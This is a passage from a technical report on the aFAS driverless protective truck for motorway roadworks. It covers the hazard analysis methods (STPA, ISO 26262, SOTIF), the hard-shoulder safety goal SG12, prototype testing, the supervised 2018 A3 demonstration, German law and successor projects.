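2. The environment model combines this with other data to locate the edges of the drivable area.
3. The control system plans a path and calculates the steering angle.
4. The steering turns the wheels and the truck moves.
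5. The sensors measure its new position, and the loop starts again.

A wrong steering angle may come from a fault at any of these points, but it can also arise when every part works. Suppose the truck is in Coupled Mode, where it ignores the lane markings and follows the motion data from the leading vehicle. The driver in front swings slightly to the left to avoid debris. The radio transmits the movement correctly, and the truck copies it correctly and enters the right-hand lane. The skill-graph method could easily miss this case, because its guide words apply to malfunctions of individual skills and no skill has malfunctioned.

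A later study from Maurer's group shows how much detail STPA can produce. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) analysed a single hazard, a Level 4 vehicle coming too close to a pedestrian. They described two dangerous behaviours, failing to stop and leaving the lane, and derived from them 12 unsafe commands and 103 scenarios. After removing causes such as failed control units and communication networks, they were left with 55 scenarios that circumstances outside the vehicle might trigger. They linked these to 18 example conditions, such as a low sun that blinds the sensors.

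However, Graubohm and colleagues stress that STPA contributes little to finding hazards, because engineers have to list the hazards before they start. They add that other publications often suggest the opposite. If the engineers forget a form of dangerous behaviour, the analysis will also lack every command and cause that belongs to it. STPA therefore cannot replace the skill graph, but engineers can use the graph to look for hazards and STPA to explain them. Neither method can show that the list of hazards is complete. Graubohm and colleagues also leave open whether anyone can check how thorough an STPA is, and whether the method scales to larger analyses.

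### ISO 26262 without a driver

Even a complete list of scenarios would leave problems with the standard itself, such as where to draw the boundary of the item. In 2015, the partners saw two possibilities. They could treat all the sensors, the decision logic and the actuators as one item, or treat the parts added for automated driving as one item and each actuator as a separate item. The truck works the same way in both cases, but the targets for random hardware failures differ.

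For ASIL D, the standard's target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour for each safety goal. If sensing and logic, steering and brakes form one item, they share this limit. If they are three items and each uses the full limit, the total can reach 3 × 10⁻⁸. The partners discussed whether driverless vehicles need the stricter, single-item definition. There is a good argument that they do, because no driver can compensate for a failure anywhere in the chain. The 2017 analysis nevertheless defined the item even more narrowly, as the AFA Logic alone. The other components inherit safety requirements from it, but these do not by themselves limit the failure rate of the whole chain.

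Controllability is harder to settle. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO26262* (Abdulkhaleq and Lammering, 2017), a presentation from the supplier Continental, lists as one problem that the standard has no method for assessing controllability when no driver is in the loop. The Braunschweig group instead rated the ability of other road users to avoid harm. This is consistent with the standard, which considers everyone involved, but it leaves the engineers with little evidence for their ratings. SAE J2980, a guide to these ratings, does not cover the hard shoulder and concentrates on systems that control the vehicle's motion. Driving-simulator tests could show how many motorists avoid a truck that drifts towards them, and this data would be a better basis than expert opinion. Stolte and colleagues themselves called for more objective methods.

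The remaining problem is harm that occurs without a malfunction. ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or as behaviour that the designers did not intend. The aFAS partners read this definition broadly enough to include a working sensor that misses a lane marking. But developing a camera to ASIL B mainly guards against faults in its hardware and software. The camera may still miss worn paint in low sun because of limits in what the technology can detect.

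The aFAS researchers found that engineers can apply ISO 26262 to a driverless vehicle, but that they have to supply much of the method themselves and the result does not cover every danger. Walter Schwertberger, MAN's project director for aFAS, told TRATON, MAN's parent company, that the standard "demands the presence of a driver" and is therefore unsuitable for driverless systems. He is right that it was written with drivers in mind, but the project partners used it to rate dozens of scenarios with an empty cab, so the researchers' narrower finding fits the evidence better.

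Three later documents address parts of this:

- **ISO 26262, second edition (2018),** extends the standard to heavy trucks and buses, so the weight of the aFAS truck would no longer put it outside the scope.
- **ISO 21448 (2022)** deals with the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), that is, with dangers that do not result from hardware or software faults. Blinded sensors belong here.
- **ISO/TS 5083 (2025)** gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. The aFAS partners had no comparable document for a Level 4 truck.

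ISO 21448 makes the largest difference for a vehicle like the aFAS truck. Engineers who apply it look for *triggering conditions*, features of a scenario that set off dangerous behaviour, and an annex shows how to find them with STPA. Graubohm and colleagues found this example incomplete because it ends with a list of causal factors and does not separate conditions outside the vehicle from weaknesses inside it. The standard also uses the term "hazardous behaviour" throughout without defining it, so they wrote their own definition. Work on this continues at Maurer's institute. Nayel Fabian Salem of the institute is a lead author of *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, 2025), which matches the terms of the two approaches and extends STPA.

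ISO 26262 is still needed alongside the new standards. Koelln (2023), in a dissertation on STPA for Level 4 and 5 vehicles, argues that the hazard analyses in ISO 26262 are no longer sufficient on their own and that engineers should supplement them with other methods.

### The aFAS procedure in a delivery depot

For their driverless delivery vans, Pandey and colleagues followed the steps of the published hazard analysis but did not use the skill graph or the scene database. Instead, they examined each function with four guide words: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. They identified eight hazardous events, all collisions with a pedestrian, and set six safety goals rated from QM to ASIL C.

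The simpler version is quick to apply, but it has the same gaps. All eight causes are losses or faults, such as failed brakes or an interrupted radio link, so they don't cover a sensor working as designed and still missing a person.

One of the ratings also breaks a rule of the standard. ISO 26262 does not allow engineers to take planned safety mechanisms into account in the hazard analysis, because the analysis is supposed to determine how good those mechanisms must be. Pandey and colleagues rate on-board obstacle detection at only ASIL B for fast vans among pedestrians, arguing that the van's automatic emergency braking makes the situation more controllable. But the braking cannot help if the obstacle detection it depends on fails, so the rating should probably be higher.

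The aFAS rating for lane keeping also relies on a safety mechanism, the steering limiter, but the limiter has its own strict safety goal.

### Maurer on inherent risk

When aFAS ended, Maurer drew a broader conclusion about autonomous road vehicles. At a colloquium in Braunschweig on 14 September 2018, he said that they carry an inherent risk that engineers can reduce but not eliminate. He predicted that reports of accidents and victims would be part of everyday life from the vehicles' introduction, because the task is complex and he expected very large numbers of them. *Elektronische Fahrzeugsysteme 2018*, his group's annual report, reprints the statement (Maurer and Bagschik, 2018).

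In the foreword, Maurer calls aFAS and its final presentation in June 2018 an important milestone on the way to this position. He says the same of his presentations at a traffic law conference in Goslar that year and of the longer paper that came out of them. He does not attribute any particular part of the argument to aFAS, and he describes the statement as an interim position.

Maurer lists the main causes of risk in driverless vehicles: machine perception, machine decisions about behaviour, incomplete or unsuitable requirements, and incomplete testing. The safety goal that the aFAS experts added late is a small example of incomplete requirements. Engineers have no way to measure completeness, so they cannot rule out other missing requirements.

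Engineers can eliminate particular risks by restricting what a vehicle does. When the aFAS partners gave up driving around obstacles in the right lane, they removed the dangers of that manoeuvre. This works for a slow truck on the hard shoulder, but a car that has to cross a city cannot avoid most of the situations that make it dangerous.

The size of the fleet also matters. If a million vehicles each drove 1,000 hours a year and just met the ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, their billion hours of driving would still produce about ten such failures a year for each safety goal. That figure includes only random hardware failures, which are not among the main causes on Maurer's list.

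## From safety goals to tests on the motorway

On 20 June 2018 the aFAS truck drove along the hard shoulder of the busy A3 motorway near Frankfurt airport with nobody on board. A person in the leading vehicle watched it and could stop it by radio. The partners had wanted to do without this supervision, but they could not fully meet safety goal SG12, under which the truck must not cross the markings of the hard shoulder.

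### From goals to requirements

A safety goal defines what the truck must not do. In the *functional safety concept* of ISO 26262, engineers decide which components must prevent it. Graubohm and Maurer describe how the aFAS partners worked out safety mechanisms and strategies for the goals and derived requirements for individual components from them. Such requirements should leave the choice of technology open, but the partners had already made some decisions about the control units that influenced the requirements. The industrial partners then translated the concept into technical requirements and built the hardware and software.

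The Braunschweig group published much of this work too. *Functional Safety Concept Generation within the Process of Preliminary Design* (2019) presents the full set of functional safety requirements for the truck and part of the argument that it is safe. Stolte, Bagschik and Maurer had published safety goals and requirements for the actuation systems of automated vehicles in 2016, because they found that researchers were only partly discussing such concepts.

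Graubohm and Maurer call the underlying principle *safety by design*. Engineers look for hazards early and change the design to avoid them. The alternative is to rely on good engineering practice and test at the end whether the vehicle is safe enough. aFAS could hardly have taken that approach with one prototype and a few months on public roads.

### How the truck was meant to stay on the hard shoulder

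Nolte and colleagues use SG12 as a worked example for Follow Mode. They turn the goal into a measurable requirement that the truck keep at least 0.28 m from the left marking of the hard shoulder. Several parts of the truck must work together to meet this requirement.

| Part | Task |
|---|---|
| Perception | Find the marking, estimate the truck's distance and angle to it, and state how uncertain the estimate is |
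| Decision logic | Check whether the truck is leaving its permitted range and, if so, trigger Safe Halt |
| Steering | Follow the planned path without overshooting it too far |
| Fallback | Brake to a standstill on the hard shoulder |

The uncertainty matters as much as the distance itself. Suppose the camera measures a distance of 0.40 m to the marking. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the chance that the truck is actually closer than 0.28 m is about 0.1%. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, it is about 12%. Nolte and colleagues also want to know whether the stated uncertainty is too low, and they require a plausibility check that rejects false detections and identifies when the system has missed a marking.

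They require the steering controller to overshoot by no more than 0.28 m. Taken literally, the two figures are consistent only if the planned path runs at least 0.56 m from the marking. A truck 2.5 m wide on a 3 m hard shoulder has only 0.5 m to spare in total. The numbers are examples and probably not the final specification, but they show that the system has to work to within a few centimetres.

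The decision logic, called the AFA Logic, had to meet ASIL B because of SG12. The separate 3° steering limit slows a departure from the shoulder but does not prevent it.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the fallback has to act. Suppose the truck is travelling at 10 km/h and drifting left at 0.4 m/s when it comes within 0.28 m of the marking. Braking at the specified 4 m/s², it takes 0.7 seconds to stop and moves another 0.14 m sideways if its heading stays the same. That leaves 0.14 m, or about 0.35 seconds, for the system to detect the drift and apply the brakes. A computer can do this, but only if the measured distance is right.

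The fallback cannot help with an error that the truck does not detect. If the camera mistakes a seam in the asphalt for the marking and reports it with high confidence, the logic and the steering will work correctly but use a false position. The truck may then cross the real marking while its measurements show a safe distance. Stopping whenever the camera reports low confidence would not solve this, and a truck that stopped too often would be of little use to a road crew.

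This chain also works only in Follow Mode, because the truck ignores the markings in Coupled Mode.

### Monitoring its own condition

Nobody is in the cab to notice when rain or dirt hides the road, so the truck has to detect this itself. Nolte and colleagues propose reusing the skill graph from the development stage. In operation, the vehicle would use a matching graph of *abilities*, which shows how well it can currently perform each skill.

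For SG12, poor visibility of the marking would lower the level for perception, then for lateral control, which depends on perception, and then for following the hard shoulder. When the system combines measurements, it has to avoid counting data twice, because two of them may rest on the same data. Nolte and colleagues therefore propose storing each combined value with a record of what went into it.

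They developed this concept for both aFAS and another project, and said that the choice of suitable measurements was still being researched. The concept explains what self-monitoring would require but does not describe the finished truck.

### The prototype

The test vehicle was a MAN TGM 18.340, a truck in the 18-tonne class with 340 horsepower. MAN Truck & Bus, in *Rückendeckung* (2018), a press release, describe its equipment:

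- cameras and radars to perceive the surroundings
- an additional sensor system, developed specially for a high safety level, that detects objects and lanes
- a wireless (WLAN) link to the leading vehicle
- displays in both vehicles that show the truck's operating state

MAN was responsible for the driving function, the radio link, the operator interface and the vehicle as a whole. The partners used mostly series-production components, including for the safety functions. This kept the prototype close to what a manufacturer could later build, but limited the project to the sensors available at the time. Patrick Jiskra, a developer at MAN, expected that a series-production version would need cheaper technology. In TRATON's *follow me autonomously*, he said the next target was driving to the site and back without a driver.

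### From the test track to moving traffic

The partners could not test the safety functions in simulation because they had no validated simulation models. In the aFAS chapter of the annual report edited by Maurer and Bagschik, Markus Steimle and Torben Stolte explain that the team therefore had to run the necessary test cases with the real truck. The tests took place on a closed section of motorway and on the route of the later demonstration. According to Graubohm and Maurer, the team also deliberately introduced faults to see whether the safety mechanisms responded.

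The tests moved step by step towards normal traffic:

| Period | Place |
|---|---|
| First years of the project | MAN's test tracks |
| Second half of 2017 | Closed-off roadworks on motorways in Hesse |
| Early 2018 | MAN's developers in Munich improve the truck |
| From March or April 2018 | Motorways in Hesse, in moving traffic |
| 20 June 2018 | Public demonstration on the A3 |

The company's accounts differ on when the truck first entered moving traffic. TRATON's article says March 2018, while MAN's press release and a later one from TRATON (2018) say early April. Graubohm and Maurer mention an earlier step on a newly built motorway that had not yet opened.

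During these tests, a driver in the truck could intervene. TRATON's article calls the truck an "autonomous driverless vehicle" even in this phase, so the term does not mean that the cab was empty.

TU Braunschweig's *EFS Jahresbericht 2019* (2019) mentions 4,000 km on public roads without an accident. The figure impressed the jury that gave MAN the Truck Innovation Award in September 2018. It may include manual driving to and from the sites, since covering that distance at 10 km/h would take 400 hours, or more than seven hours on every working day between early April and the demonstration.

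Even if the truck drove all 4,000 km automatically, covering that distance without an accident would be weak evidence of safety. A vehicle that had an accident every 1,300 km on average would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. A driver could also intervene, and may have prevented accidents. The number of interventions would be more informative than the number of accidents, but neither MAN's press release nor the annual reports give it.

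### The drive with nobody on board

Graubohm and Maurer report that, for the demonstration, the person who could intervene moved from the truck to the leading vehicle and could only stop the truck by radio. Steimle and Stolte describe the same arrangement. Employees of Hessen Mobil carried out the whole demonstration themselves, which showed that a road crew could fit the truck into its normal work.

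The truck therefore ran in open traffic with nobody on board, but under supervision. Steimle and Stolte distinguish between unmanned and fully automated operation. In their view, the project achieved the first, which protects the employee who used to sit in the cab. It narrowly missed fully automated operation in public traffic because the available perception technology could not determine the truck's position relative to the left marking with the required safety integrity.

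They do not say how large the gap was, or whether the trouble was in the hardware, the software or the detection. "Narrowly" may be fair because only one requirement was missing. But SG12 is meant to keep the truck out of moving traffic, so the partners could not do without it.

The project had ruled out this solution at the start, when Stolte and colleagues assumed in 2015 that a crew member in the leading vehicle could not watch the truck reliably. Watching it is easier during a single announced demonstration than over months of routine work, because the observer has one task and knows that it matters. However, even an attentive observer might react too late. In the example above, if the observer took 1.5 seconds to react, the truck would drift 0.6 m before the brakes acted and would stop with its side almost half a metre over the marking. This assumes that the observer notices the drift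 at once, which is unlikely from 90 m away. The emergency stop could have kept the truck from driving far into the lane, but probably not from crossing the marking.

The partners had designed the truck for SAE Level 4, but because a supervisor constantly monitored it, the drive counted as Level 2 at most.

TÜV Süd, a German inspection company, reviewed the concept for operation without a supervisor. Steimle and Stolte write that all partners were convinced the concept was suitable for public traffic. The truck that drove on the A3 did not fully implement it.

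### Permission to drive without a human

German traffic law assumed that every vehicle had a driver, and it didn't change enough during the project to allow for aFAS. According to the research service of the Bundestag, an amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic took effect for Germany in March 2016, and two new sections of the Road Traffic Act followed in June 2017. The new sections allow a car or truck to drive itself in highly or fully automated mode if the driver uses the function as intended. The driver may turn away from the traffic but has to remain ready to take over, which nobody can do if the cab is empty.

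Gerd Riegelhuth of Hessen Mobil told TRATON that the rules covered automated driving but not vehicles without a human driver, and that many laws and regulations would have to change. He called the 2017 amendment a step in the right direction.

Nolte and colleagues attribute the truck's maximum speed of 10 km/h to the United Nations steering regulation, UN R79. Much of the safety case also depends on this low speed, so a faster version would have needed both a new hazard analysis and a different legal basis.

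The drive on the A3 therefore needed special permission. Neither the annual report nor MAN's press release identifies the permit, its conditions or the authority that granted it. The authority may have insisted on a supervisor, but Steimle and Stolte give only the technical reason.

In July 2021 Germany introduced a law on autonomous driving that allows driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. Under a 2022 ordinance, the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit for the vehicle, the responsible road authority approves the area, and the owner then registers the vehicle.

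The law replaces the driver with a *technical supervisor*, who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres from outside but does not have to watch it all the time. If the vehicle reaches its limits, it must put itself into a minimal-risk state. This resembles the original aFAS design, which had an operator in the leading vehicle and Safe Halt as the fallback. The truck demonstrated in 2018 would still have had difficulty qualifying, because it depended on someone watching it. The problem with the lane marking also remained after the law removed the legal obstacle. Moving roadworks happen across the whole motorway network, so an operator would need approval for far more than one fixed route.

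In Austria, by contrast, developers may test an automated system on the road only if it fits one of the test cases listed under the rules in AustriaTech's *Automated Driving Regulation Austria* (2022). A driverless protective vehicle can therefore be tested there only if one of these cases covers it.

### After aFAS

MAN planned to use the results in later series development and in research such as platooning, in which trucks follow each other closely and automatically. In its press release, MAN did not announce a protective vehicle for sale.

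At TU Braunschweig, aFAS helped make the safety of automated vehicles a new focus of Maurer's group. A later project, SET Level 4to5, developed simulation methods for testing Level 4 and 5 vehicles, addressing a gap that had made the aFAS tests harder. It began in March 2019 with 20 partners and 16.5 million euros of federal funding. The group contributed methods from aFAS for generating scenarios and defining requirements for simulation models.

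The closest successor on the motorway was ATLAS-L4, a project on driverless trucks that carry goods between logistics centres. It ran from January 2022 to June 2025, according to MAN Truck & Bus' *Gemeinsamer Schlussbericht* (2025), the joint final report. MAN led the consortium again, and TU Braunschweig and Robert Bosch Automotive Steering returned as partners. TÜV Süd, which had reviewed the aFAS concept as an outsider, was now a partner too.

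Fraunhofer AISEC, another partner, describes ATLAS-L4 as the first application of the German law on autonomous driving to truck traffic between logistics hubs. Indian Autos Blog's *MAN Becomes First Commercial Vehicle Company to Send an Autonomous Truck* reports that the motorway company examined MAN's concept before the Federal Motor Transport Authority approved the tests, and that MAN still planned to have a safety driver in the cab.

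The task was also harder than in aFAS, because a truck in a driving lane cannot simply stop when something fails. Maurer's group used part of the funding to study the rules, and in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) examined how regulation uses the terms "safety" and "risk".

Work on maintenance vehicles continued separately. In 2024 the Federal Highway Research Institute published research on autonomous systems for road maintenance. The research selected three use cases for further projects and recommended studying the role of the technical supervisor, for instance in a pilot project. It also described an autonomous base vehicle as promising because crews could fit it with different equipment. These recommendations suggest that, six years after the drive on the A3, German road authorities were not yet routinely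 using autonomous maintenance vehicles.

In the United States, Colorado's transportation department presented a crash-protection truck in 2017 that follows a leading vehicle in much the same way. Road authorities that own such trucks may still run them with someone on board, and it remains unclear whether any authority has a driverless protective vehicle in regular service in 2026.
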